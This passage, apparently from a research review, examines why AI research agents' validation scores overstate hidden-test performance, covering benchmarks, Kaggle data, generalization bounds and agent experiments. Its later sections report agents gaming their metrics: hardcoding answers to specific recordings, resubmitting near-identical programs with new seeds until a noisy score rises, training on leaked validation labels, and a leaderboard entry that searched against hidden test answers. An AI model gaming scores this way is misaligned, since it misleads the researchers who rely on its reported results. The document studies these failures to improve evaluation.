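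This check can't detect overfitting that made the whole collection of programs worse, because both methods choose from the same collection, all of which the agent developed using the search part. Selecting on the untouched part would then only have found the best of those worse programs. The steady rise in hidden-test performance is better evidence against such overfitting, but it shows only that real progress outweighed any overfitting that occurred. Measuring the overfitting directly would require the score drop on the search part and how it changed over the run.

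Even with the procedure, oracle selection did about 4 percentile points better than AIRA2's own choice at 24 hours, and slightly less than 4 points better at 72 hours. The real selection loss is smaller, because the oracle benefits from luck on the hidden test. The gap between them didn't grow over the two extra days, even though the search produced more programs and gave the oracle more chances of a lucky pick. This is further evidence against overfitting.

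In the row for independent attempts, the agents start from scratch each time and the selection part picks the winner, so they never adjust a program to its validation score. This version leveled off at about 65, which one would expect when the agent keeps drawing programs from the same pool, as in Hu and Tang's model. AIRA2's feedback-driven search, which uses the validation score repeatedly, scored about 11 points higher at 72 hours. That would be surprising if the search were mostly fitting noise.

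### Which part of the procedure matters

The procedure fixes the examples, hides their labels, takes the metric out of the program, chooses the final program on separate data, and replaces cross-validation with a single training run. The ablation removes all of these changes together, so it doesn't show which one made the difference. The comparison between the search and selection parts suggests that separate data for the final choice added little, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effects of the other changes.

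*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), an independent study from EPFL and Apple, provides some evidence on consistency alone. The study ran several kinds of agent for 24 hours on 29 MLE-bench competitions, using the open-weight model GLM 5.2. Each agent scored its own programs. One design ran a series of independent sessions of up to six hours each and submitted the result with the best reported score. Another, Malena, was a single session that lasted the full 24 hours.

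The independent sessions fell 6.8 percentile points short of oracle selection. The single session fell 1.9 points short, the smallest gap of any design, even though no labels were hidden from it. Brilliantov and colleagues presume this is because the single session reuses the same validation code throughout, so its scores are comparable with each other.

The single session's actual submissions also ranked 5.1 percentile points higher. The two gaps differ by 5.0 points, so the best programs from each design must have been about equally good. Nearly all of the single session's advantage came from choosing better among its programs.

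The single session's small gap could also come partly from similarity among its programs. The session mostly edits one pipeline, so its programs make similar errors and the oracle gains less from luck. In the earlier example with 16 equally good programs, a correlation of 0.9 between their errors cut the oracle's lucky gain by a factor of about three. The gaps of the two designs here differ by a factor of 3.6. The experiment can't separate the effect of similar programs from that of reliable scores.

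A second experiment in the same study is harder to explain by luck. On 14 competitions, Brilliantov and colleagues compared one day-long session with versions that had helpers or ran several sessions at once. The mean percentile ranks were:

| | Chosen by reported validation score | Oracle selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One session that can delegate to subagents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
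| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three sessions found better programs than one, but about half of that gain disappeared when programs were chosen by reported score. The inconsistent-scoring view predicts this loss, because each session writes its own validation code and the program with the highest reported score is chosen across all sessions. More programs also give the oracle more chances to pick one that scored well by luck, so this row alone is weak evidence for the view.

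The last row has the same number of sessions as the row above, but its gap is more than twice as large. The medal rate was 53.0% with oracle selection and 33.3% with the reported scores. The messages somewhat lowered the quality of the best program, but they harmed the choice between programs much more. The reason is unclear, though a session with an inflated score may have passed on the method behind it. The intervals around these averages are wide (53.5 to 64.1 for the 58.9), so the experiment is worth repeating before building on the result.

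Meta researchers, including several who had worked on AIRA2, later applied Hidden Consistent Evaluation to a different benchmark. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a language model can predict which of 15 proposed programs is worth running. The researchers ran a greedy agent for 24 hours on 20 research tasks drawn from published papers, with ten runs per task. For reference, they also ran two versions that executed all 15 programs at every step and kept the best, one judging by validation score and the other by hidden-test score.

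With consistent scoring, guiding the search by validation score instead of hidden-test score lost little. On a scale where 0 is the worst result any agent got and 1 is the best published result, picking a program at random gave 0.684, picking by validation score gave 0.748, and picking by hidden-test score gave 0.759. Picking by validation score therefore achieved about 85% of the gain over random picking that the hidden-test score did. The search was greedy, and greedy searches seemed to lose the most when Toledo and colleagues replaced test scores with validation scores during the search.

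Foster and colleagues also tried having the language model choose the final submission. This did no significantly better than taking the program with the best validation score, and they credit the scoring procedure for leaving little room for improvement. They didn't run the agent without the procedure, so their result shows that validation scores can be a good guide when it is used, but not how much the procedure contributes.

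All of these studies cover fairly short searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent working through experiments one at a time produces 1 to 20 programs a day. At that rate, eight parallel workers would produce roughly 24 to 480 programs in three days. An agent that learned only whether each program beat the current best would get at most one bit of information from each, which would let it memorize little of a validation set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

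## The view that ordinary research barely overfits

Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced the decline in long runs to faulty scores, but left open whether agents would overfit a reliable validation score in a long enough search. Human researchers have done something similar for years, tuning models against the same leaderboards and public test sets, and later checks on data nobody had tuned on showed that most of the progress was real. This third view holds that reusing a consistently scored validation set of decent size does little harm in ordinary research, so a large gap must have some other cause.

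### Why reuse ought to be dangerous

The good record is surprising because a validation set is easy to abuse. In a yes-or-no task with 5,000 validation examples, a contestant could submit 500 files of random guesses. Every file would have a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest would score about 52% through the ordinary best-of-k effect. The contestant could then score much higher by reversing every answer in the files that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 500 files on each example. The combined file would score about 60% on the validation examples, although its true accuracy would still be 50%.

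The trick requires knowing only whether each file scored above or below half. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that Kaggle guards against such tricks by limiting how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precise a score they see. They proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

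*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compares public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The public score corresponds to the validation score and the private score to the hidden-test score. Contestants submit predictions for all the test examples without knowing which ones are public. If the split is random, the two scores should differ only because of chance and overfitting to the public examples. In 34 of the competitions, the metric was plain accuracy.

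In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close to equal. Widespread overfitting would have raised public accuracy while private accuracy stalled. The busiest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions. The exception was a robotics contest, whose organizers confirmed that the public and private examples were not a simple random split.

The submissions with the highest public scores are the most likely to be overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10%. Among the four largest accuracy competitions, two showed almost no shift between public and private scores, and two showed a shift of about one point. In one of those two, a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores were higher. In the other, a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, the private scores were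 higher.

They also checked for gaps too small to see on a plot. For each submission, they kept the total number of errors fixed and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. The excess was biggest in the top 10% and smallest in first submissions, which teams made before they had any feedback to adapt to. This looks like mild overfitting, or at least like selection of lucky scores. But with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a gap of a few tenths of a point is larger than chance would usually produce.

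In all but five of the accuracy competitions, the average difference between public and private scores was within about 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The five exceptions were the robotics contest, a contest whose roughly 4,000 test examples came from the brain recordings of seven people, and three contests that each had a public or private set of 209 examples or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

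Human contestants work under limits that an agent usually doesn't have. At five submissions a day, the majority-vote trick would take 100 days. Contestants who chase the public score can also lose the prize. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a newer survey that includes forecasting contests, also found that public and private scores mostly move together, with an average discrepancy of 5–10% pooled across many metrics. Two of the most striking shifts it reports came in contests where the private data covered a later period than the public data.

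### New test sets for old benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a decade's worth of published models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily reused benchmarks in computer vision. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers repeated the original procedures for collecting and labeling images to make new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

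That could be the result of ten years of overfitting, but there are other possibilities. Recht and colleagues write the change in a model's error rate L, from the old test set S to the new one S′, as a sum of three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)],

where D and D′ are the populations of images behind the two test sets. The first part is adaptive overfitting to the old test set. The second is a difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is sampling luck, which is normally within 1 point for 10,000 images.

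One model's drop doesn't show how large each part is, but comparing many models helps. Older models lost more accuracy than later ones, whereas adaptive overfitting should have hurt later models more because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set. On CIFAR-10, an early convolutional network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model at the time fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Across all the models, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

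A difference in difficulty is the more likely cause, and it turned out to be easy to create by accident. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of images, which differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11.7-point drop it measured to a bias in how the replication had estimated how often workers picked each image. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points unexplained.

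Recht and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss from overfitting that is the same for every model. Judging by the remainder of 3.6 points, any such loss on ImageNet is probably a few points at most. It would make the score drop larger but cause no selection loss.

### Short recipes leave little room for overfitting

One explanation for this record is that successful machine learning recipes are short. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) proposes estimating how much a model could have absorbed from a test set by finding the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild the model. The expert is assumed to know the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. A line naming the architecture, the optimizer and a few settings may be enough to describe a good image classifier, while a description of the majority-vote file would have to list 500 separate yes-or-no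 results.

The link between short descriptions and small gaps is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a search can only end in one of M models, and this list doesn't depend on the validation examples. For any one model, the chance that its validation score is more than ε away from its true score is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation examples and scores run from 0 to 1. The chance that this happens to at least one of the M models is at most M times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

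ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a validation score within ε of its true score, including whichever one the search picks. For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.9 points for one model and 4.2 points for a million. The number of models, M, can be very large before the guarantee becomes useless, because ε depends on M only through its logarithm.

### Rebuilding an agent's result from 32 tokens

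Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this explanation on AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Agents suit this test better than people do because a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what is in its prompt.

An agent running on Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds per task. The validation examples stayed outside its workspace and a separate program did the scoring, which prevented the inconsistent scores that affected Toledo and colleagues' agents. The prompt was neutral and told the agent to "let the metric decide." For most tasks, the validation set and the hidden test set were random halves of the same pool of examples.

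The validation and hidden-test scores stayed close throughout the search on all eight datasets. The researchers then tested each checkpoint at which the agent had set a new best validation score. A second agent read the record of the run and compressed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A third agent had to rebuild the model from this prompt, the training data and some starter code, without the validation data. A checkpoint passed if the rebuilt model's validation score was no more than 5% worse, in relative terms, than the original's.

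| Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Image generation on CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet classification | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
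| Language modeling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

Of the 41 checkpoints, 38 passed. The prompts are written in shorthand. In the 64-token version of the test, one prompt for the language-modeling task begins "12L 768 6h128 rope," where "12L" means 12 layers and "768" is the width. For a language model with about 30 non-default choices, performance held up when the researchers cut the prompt to 16 tokens but collapsed at 8, which left no room for the batch size and two architectural settings.

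As a control, the researchers gave the rebuilding agents a blank prompt on six of the datasets. These agents did about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the later gains depended on the prompt.

The 5% tolerance is generous, however. On movie-review sentiment, the best model in a related set of runs scored 94.3%, which would put the threshold at 89.5%. Agents with blank prompts reached 91.1%, so they would have passed. They would also have passed on the census data, with 79.2% against a threshold of 77.8%. The eight checkpoints on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the strategies compress well. The gene-expression task is a better test, since the blank prompt gave 61.8% and the threshold would be about 71%. On CIFAR-10, the tolerance is nearly 5 accuracy points, so the test can detect gross overfitting but not a gap of one or two points. The close match between validation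 and hidden-test scores is more direct evidence for small gaps.

The formal guarantee is weak here too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that ε is about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6 points for 50,000. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt model, not the original. Bertran and colleagues treat the token count as a practical measure of simplicity, because the compressing agent's prompts come from a much smaller set than all possible strings.

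### Telling the agent only yes or no

In a second test, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. This single bit is less feedback than the rounded score that Blum and Hardt's leaderboard gives.

The guarantee is much tighter in this setting because the possible histories are easy to count. Let T be the maximum number of attempts and K the maximum number of improvements, both fixed before the run. Once the training data and the agent's random seeds are fixed, the agent's behavior depends only on the answers it gets, so each sequence of answers leads to one particular model. The first attempt always counts as an improvement. The j-th improvement therefore depends on where the other j − 1 fell among the remaining T − 1 attempts, and the number of possibilities is the binomial coefficient

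N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score of the model at every improvement j is within

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

of its true score. Here δ_j is the share of the error allowance δ that goes to improvement j, and an equal division gives δ_j = δ/K. In the paper's example, n = 5,000, T = 50, K = 7 and δ = 0.05:

| Improvement j | Possible histories N_j | ε_j (points) |
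|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

By the same reasoning, an agent that saw full accuracy scores could receive any of 5,001 values each time, and the guarantee after 49 scores would be about 20 points. The restriction to a few improvements also matters, because with 500 unrestricted yes-or-no answers, ε would be almost 19 points, which is large enough to allow the 10-point majority-vote trick. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proved that bounds of this type are tight in the worst case, up to a constant factor, so no general guarantee can be much better.

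For classification, Bertran and colleagues use a tighter version of the bound that relies on the lower variance of accuracies near 100%. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy is 94%, it narrows the interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, the half-widths range from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The gaps between validation and hidden-test scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points and fell within the bounds on all five tasks.

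Gaps near the top of that range may still include some overfitting. At the accuracies the agents finally reached, a model's scores on two random samples of these sizes would typically differ by half a point or less. Picking the model with the highest validation score from 50 equally good ones would add at most about 0.8 points to the gap. A 1.9-point gap in a final model would be somewhat larger than these two effects usually produce.

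On the hidden tests of all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores, with three runs of each kind. Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful validation signal is coarse. An agent mostly chooses between strategies that differ enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Purdue University study, gives some support for this view with a different model. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B proposed up to eight changes per round to a classifier of forest types, over 200 rounds. The simplest version of the method accepted whichever change gained most on a fixed evaluation set. In 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, true accuracy rose by 7.04 points on average, and the evaluation set overstated the gain by 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the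 overstatement was 0.15 points.

The overall gain was therefore almost entirely real, even though nearly 20% of the accepted changes at 2,000 examples brought no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples. Some of these may have been real gains too small to measure. Their own method, REUSE, requires stronger evidence and returns only the decision to accept or reject. It accepted no changes that failed to improve results on the fresh examples, and its final gain was just as large, at 7.02 points. As in Bertran and colleagues' runs, withholding the scores did not reduce the gain, although the proposing model here could also learn from 20,000 development examples.

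Sun and colleagues list Bertran and colleagues' work among methods that don't fully account for what the accept-or-reject decisions reveal. That criticism doesn't seem to apply to the one-bit bound, which counts every possible history of decisions. REUSE uses nearly the same count, with an extra factor for choosing among several candidates in each round. The one-bit bound limits how far a score can be from its true value, while REUSE limits the chance that any accepted change is useless.

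### Agents told to win at all costs

The short-recipe explanation can be tested. If an agent's gains come from peculiarities of the validation examples, a fresh agent with a short prompt and no access to those examples shouldn't reproduce the gains. To check this, Bertran and colleagues set up runs in which overfitting was easy. They told the agent to maximize validation accuracy at all costs and let it open the validation files, including the labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, from 5,000 to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and from 25,000 to 500 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and the gene-expression data, they added wrong labels, which reward memorization.

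The agents trained on the validation data. Some fine-tuned their models on it, some mixed it into the training set, and some trained only on it in a second phase. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden-test score in relative terms. In the runs the paper plots, the two scores improved together at first, then the validation score kept improving while the hidden-test score stalled or fell.

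These gains disappeared when fresh agents rebuilt the models from 128-token descriptions of the strategies. The researchers flagged a checkpoint when the rebuilt model's validation score was more than 5% worse than the original's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The perfect detection rate shows only that 128 tokens can't carry the content of a validation set, which was nearly certain in advance. A model rebuilt without the validation data should score about the same on validation and hidden examples. So if the original's validation score is more than 10% too high, the rebuilt model can come within 5% of that score only by being clearly better than the original.

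The stress test also changed the prompt, the access to data and often the size and quality of the validation set all at once. The agents used that access to train on the validation labels, which is leakage. Adaptive overfitting through scores alone is a different and slower process. The more relevant case for most benchmarks would be an agent that is under strong pressure to score well but can see only the scores, and the stress test doesn't cover it.

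### Conditions the evidence depends on

The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' main runs had at least 5,000 examples, and most had 20,000 or more. Evidence from much smaller sets is less reassuring. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a search process rewrite the harness (the program around a language model that gives it tools) using 45 tasks from a benchmark of command-line work. They picked the best version on 10 other tasks and tested it on 34 more. The average success rate of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search, although the same kind of search had improved results on the tasks it was optimizing. A success rate measured on only 10 tasks has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

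The searches were also short in the sense that matters for the bound, with each run producing four to eight improvements. On the GPU tasks, each training run could last only 5 to 10 minutes. A Kaggle agent with 24 hours can train larger models, average many of them and tune hundreds of settings, and each of these choices is another chance to fit noise. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found that ordinary automated tuning overfit this way in over half the runs of some collections.

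The neutral prompt probably helped as well. An agent told to decide by the metric has little reason to try seed farming (resubmitting nearly the same model with different random seeds until one scores well by chance). But Gallego found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI often wrote programs specialized to the visible test settings without being told to game the score.

All the agents in the main study were instances of Claude Opus, including those that compressed the strategies and rebuilt them. A 32-token description works only if the reader already knows the shorthand, and a weaker model might need far more tokens. Other models may also search differently. The 18-point gap on OWE-Bench, which covered fourteen models, is far larger than any in these experiments, but most of that benchmark's tasks don't involve training models on standard datasets.

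Memorization is harder to rule out. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the movie-review data are public and widely used, and Claude may have seen their test examples in training, or at least many recipes for doing well on them. The one-bit bound assumes that the validation examples influence the agent only through the yes-or-no answers, so it would not hold if the agent had memorized examples. Bertran and colleagues reply that the agents improved over many rounds instead of starting at their best, and that very short prompts did worse. Both observations are evidence against the agent already knowing the answers, but they don't exclude partial knowledge.

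These experiments also could not detect overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set as a whole. A recipe that researchers have tuned on that test set for years may score slightly too high on all 10,000 images. The validation and hidden examples are two halves of the test set, so both scores would be inflated equally and no gap would appear. The results of Recht and colleagues suggest that such inflation is small, at least for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gene-expression task avoids the problem because a program generates its data from random numbers, so there is no public test set to remember. Validation and hidden-test scores stayed close on that task too, but it is only one task, and Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments on datasets collected after the model's training ended.

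## The view that agents exploit the score they are shown

In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, large gaps appeared only when the agents could open the validation labels and were told to win at all costs. A fourth view is that most large gaps arise similarly, when an agent raises the visible score without improving the system it is optimizing. Whether it does so depends more on the model behind the agent, its instructions and what it can access than on the amount of search. If this is right, two agents that run the same loop on the same data can have very different gaps, and new instructions or tighter access should shrink a gap even if the search stays the same.

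### Two agents in the same loop

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two commercial coding agents a task from their own product, an app that checks how well people have memorized the Quran. The agent's program takes an error-ridden transcript from a speech recognizer and has to identify the recited verses and assign each word to its verse, or abstain if the recording isn't a recitation. The data are 258 recordings from the app's users, including four that aren't recitations.

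The error is the sum of three parts (wrong verses, misplaced words and failures to abstain), so lower is better. Every run started from a program that always abstains, which scores 2.0. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour, and kept a change only if it lowered the error.

The first study had no hidden data. The agents scored their programs on all 258 recordings, and the scoring report printed the correct verses after each failure. Claude's runs ended at a mean error of 0.078 and Codex's at 0.007. Both agents developed much the same alignment algorithm, and after 13 experiments, about when Claude's runs stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044. In all three of its runs, Codex then continued and wrote the answers to particular recordings into its program. Its final programs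 each contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The count would also include any legitimate constants.

Two of the Codex programs scored 0.005 and 0.006, better than the official answers, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. The instructions did not forbid any of this.

For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a hidden test and left 151 for the agents, with two non-recitations on each side. They took the correct verses out of the scoring report. They told both agents that a hidden set existed and that memorizing wouldn't carry over to it. They also gave each run its own clean copy of the files, because one Codex run had read a rival's unfinished work through a shared file history. The results were:

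| Run | Experiments | Validation error | Hidden-test error | Score drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.036 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.055 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.079 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.071 |

(These are errors, so the drop is the hidden-test figure minus the validation figure.)

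One recording accounts for nearly all of the second Codex run's large drop. The program treated a non-recitation as a recitation. The hidden set has only two non-recitations, so one such mistake adds 0.5 to the error. Without this mistake, the hidden-test error would have been 0.088, in line with the other Codex runs.

The researchers had fixed three hypotheses before the runs:

1. Codex would have a much larger score drop than Claude. On average it did, by 0.231 to 0.052, and the researchers count this as confirmed. However, leaving out the one missed rejection cuts Codex's average to about 0.065, only a quarter more than Claude's.
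2. Codex's lead would shrink or reverse on hidden data. They call this half-confirmed. The tenfold lead disappeared, but they had expected Codex's solutions to transfer badly, and the core of those solutions transferred better than Claude's. On verses and words alone, Codex's mean hidden-test error was 0.085 and Claude's was 0.121.
3. Every run would stay far better than the program that always abstains. This held, with errors 3.4 to 25 times lower.

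The first study supports the exploitation view. With the same loop and data, one agent memorized answers in all three runs and the other in none. Memorization also stopped when the set-up changed, since no Codex program in the second study contained a verse number. But the researchers changed four things at once (the warning, the hidden set, the trimmed report and the isolation), so the experiment can't show which of them stopped the memorization.

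The second study fits the view less well, because performance still dropped from validation to hidden test in all six runs after the memorization had gone. Codex's two long runs got the validation error down to about 0.008 and its short run stopped at 0.045, yet all three had nearly the same hidden-test error on verses and words. The extra dozen experiments improved the validation score but little else, which is ordinary, harmless overfitting. The hidden recordings were probably no harder than the visible ones, because in three further runs with another coding tool, Cursor, which made only 5 to 9 experiments per run, the hidden-test error was lower than the validation error every time.

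Three runs per agent are too few to show how either model family behaves in general, and Askarbekuly and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The two agents also ran on different days.

### Resubmitting until a score comes up high

If a score is partly random, an agent can raise it without knowing any answers by resubmitting near-copies until one scores high by chance (seed farming).

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, found this behavior in the logs of its own automated research. Its 2026 post, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, covers three tasks, each given to a fleet of 4 to 6 Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A grader scored every submission on data the agents couldn't see and posted the result on a leaderboard. Arcadia calls this the held-out metric, but it worked as a validation score because the agents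 could tune to it throughout the run. The post gives no score on data that the agents got no feedback from, so the logs are evidence of how the agents behaved but not of how large any gap was.

In the first task, the agents had to teach a model made-up bundles of concepts. The leaderboard score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. The team later copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were trying to do. One agent had decided that the metric was "noise-dominated" and had made more than ten submissions in a row with near-duplicate settings. It said it was treating them as independent draws "because the finalist takes my maximum," and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier. Another had given up on the public data and was optimizing the leaderboard score directly.

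Seed farming took over the third task, in which the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community. Language models judged the drafts, and one agent noted that the same content had scored both 5.75 and 3.0. Soon all the agents were resubmitting the same text in a loop, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and finally supplied their own draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a rerun without these interventions, which used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5. Arcadia Impact cautions that the task fixed its conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

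The second task went best, though by accident. The agents had to build a hidden behavior into a model that would survive later training, and their score reached its maximum almost at once. Since they could not raise it further, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. A rerun went much the same way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report exploits by agents they built at Anthropic to study how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

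A reader who commented under Arcadia's post had tried to prevent the problem in a personal project by telling the agent, Claude Fable, twice that its real goal was a separate test set whose scores it would never see. The agent's task was to write an algorithm that redraws images out of polygons, and it could submit programs to a server that returned a validation score. The last 13 of its 20 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds. The reader had also told it to keep going until it had made 20 submissions, so it may have run out of ideas with 13 left.

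On a fixed validation set, seed farming is the best-of-k effect done on purpose, and it gains little. Suppose 13 equally good candidates have a true accuracy of 80% and an agent scores each on 1,000 examples. The best score will be 2.1 points too high if the candidates' errors are unrelated, and 0.7 points too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is probably closer to what happens when only the seed changes. An honest agent that tried 13 different but equally good ideas would show a similar or larger drop on the hidden test, so researchers can't identify seed farming from the drop and have to read the submissions. Seed farming also can't explain a large gap unless the score is very noisy, as it was with Arcadia's judges. It probably does more harm by using up attempts than by inflating the score.

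### Differences between models, prompts and access

Larger experiments give better estimates of how much exploitation depends on the model. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial prediction tasks with a shortcut that works on the visible test data and fails on hidden data. Seven agents made about 180 runs each. Two language models judged whether the final program exploited the shortcut, and on average they found that 57.1% of runs did. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although many of the Kimi runs logged no experiments.

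The gaps in these runs were much larger where the judges saw an exploit. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop was 25 points in exploiting runs and 0.5 points in the rest. This comparison is partly circular because the judges saw the hidden-test scores, and their instructions let them count a run as an exploit even when ordinary optimization had produced the gap through overfitting.

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would exploit validation labels left in their workspace. They gave 13 agents 34 tasks, most of them from Kaggle, and had a simulated user ask for a higher score in each of up to 30 rounds. The agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, usually by copying them into the predictions or training on them. GPT models did so in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while one Llama model never did. In a small trial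 on census data, with 200 validation and 200 hidden examples, all ten runs reached 100% validation accuracy, but accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%.

When the simulated user applied stronger pressure, the first exploit came in round 4 on average instead of round 20. Chen, Lau and colleagues added explicit wording against exploits in some runs, and the exploit rate in those runs fell from 100% to 8.3%. In Prasad and colleagues' tasks, a warning about leakage and similar shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The warning helped most with GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

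The two results may differ because some shortcuts are easier to recognize as cheating. Copying a label is plainly cheating. In one *BAITBENCH* task, however, the shortcut is to predict a value from earlier results for the same user or device. This is normal practice in many real projects, and it fails here only because the hidden data contain new users or devices. *BAITBENCH*'s standard instructions already forbade using the test labels directly. The exploit rate was 16.3% on the task where those labels offered the only way to gain, against 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two. A clear ban on one specific act may therefore work much better than a general warning.

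### Searching on the hidden grade

Sometimes an agent's developers build the exploit into the search. In February 2026, hundredwz submitted scores for LoongFlow, an agent that evolves programs over many rounds, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another user objected that LoongFlow's code graded every candidate against the hidden test answers and used the grade as the search's fitness signal, and added that the team had acknowledged this earlier.

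The maintainers accepted the entry, and the leaderboard now marks it for known leakage. The mark depends on developers' own disclosures, so an unmarked entry could have the same problem. Of the 26 entries in Chan and colleagues' table, 12 have no public source code for outsiders to check.

LoongFlow won medals in 62.7% of runs on the full benchmark, compared with 61.3% for the best unmarked entry in that table. In Toledo and colleagues' experiment, a similar arrangement raised medal rates on Lite by 9.4 to 16.6 points. LoongFlow uses a newer model and a different search, so its advantage could be smaller or larger. This practice can't be detected from a score drop, because the score the agent sees is the hidden-test score.

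*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) describes a milder case. Its developers saw the agent's grades on MLE-bench Lite between rounds of development, and the grades influenced their later engineering. They present the result as a record of the whole campaign, not an estimate of how often a finished agent would win a medal.

### Why exploits and search are hard to separate

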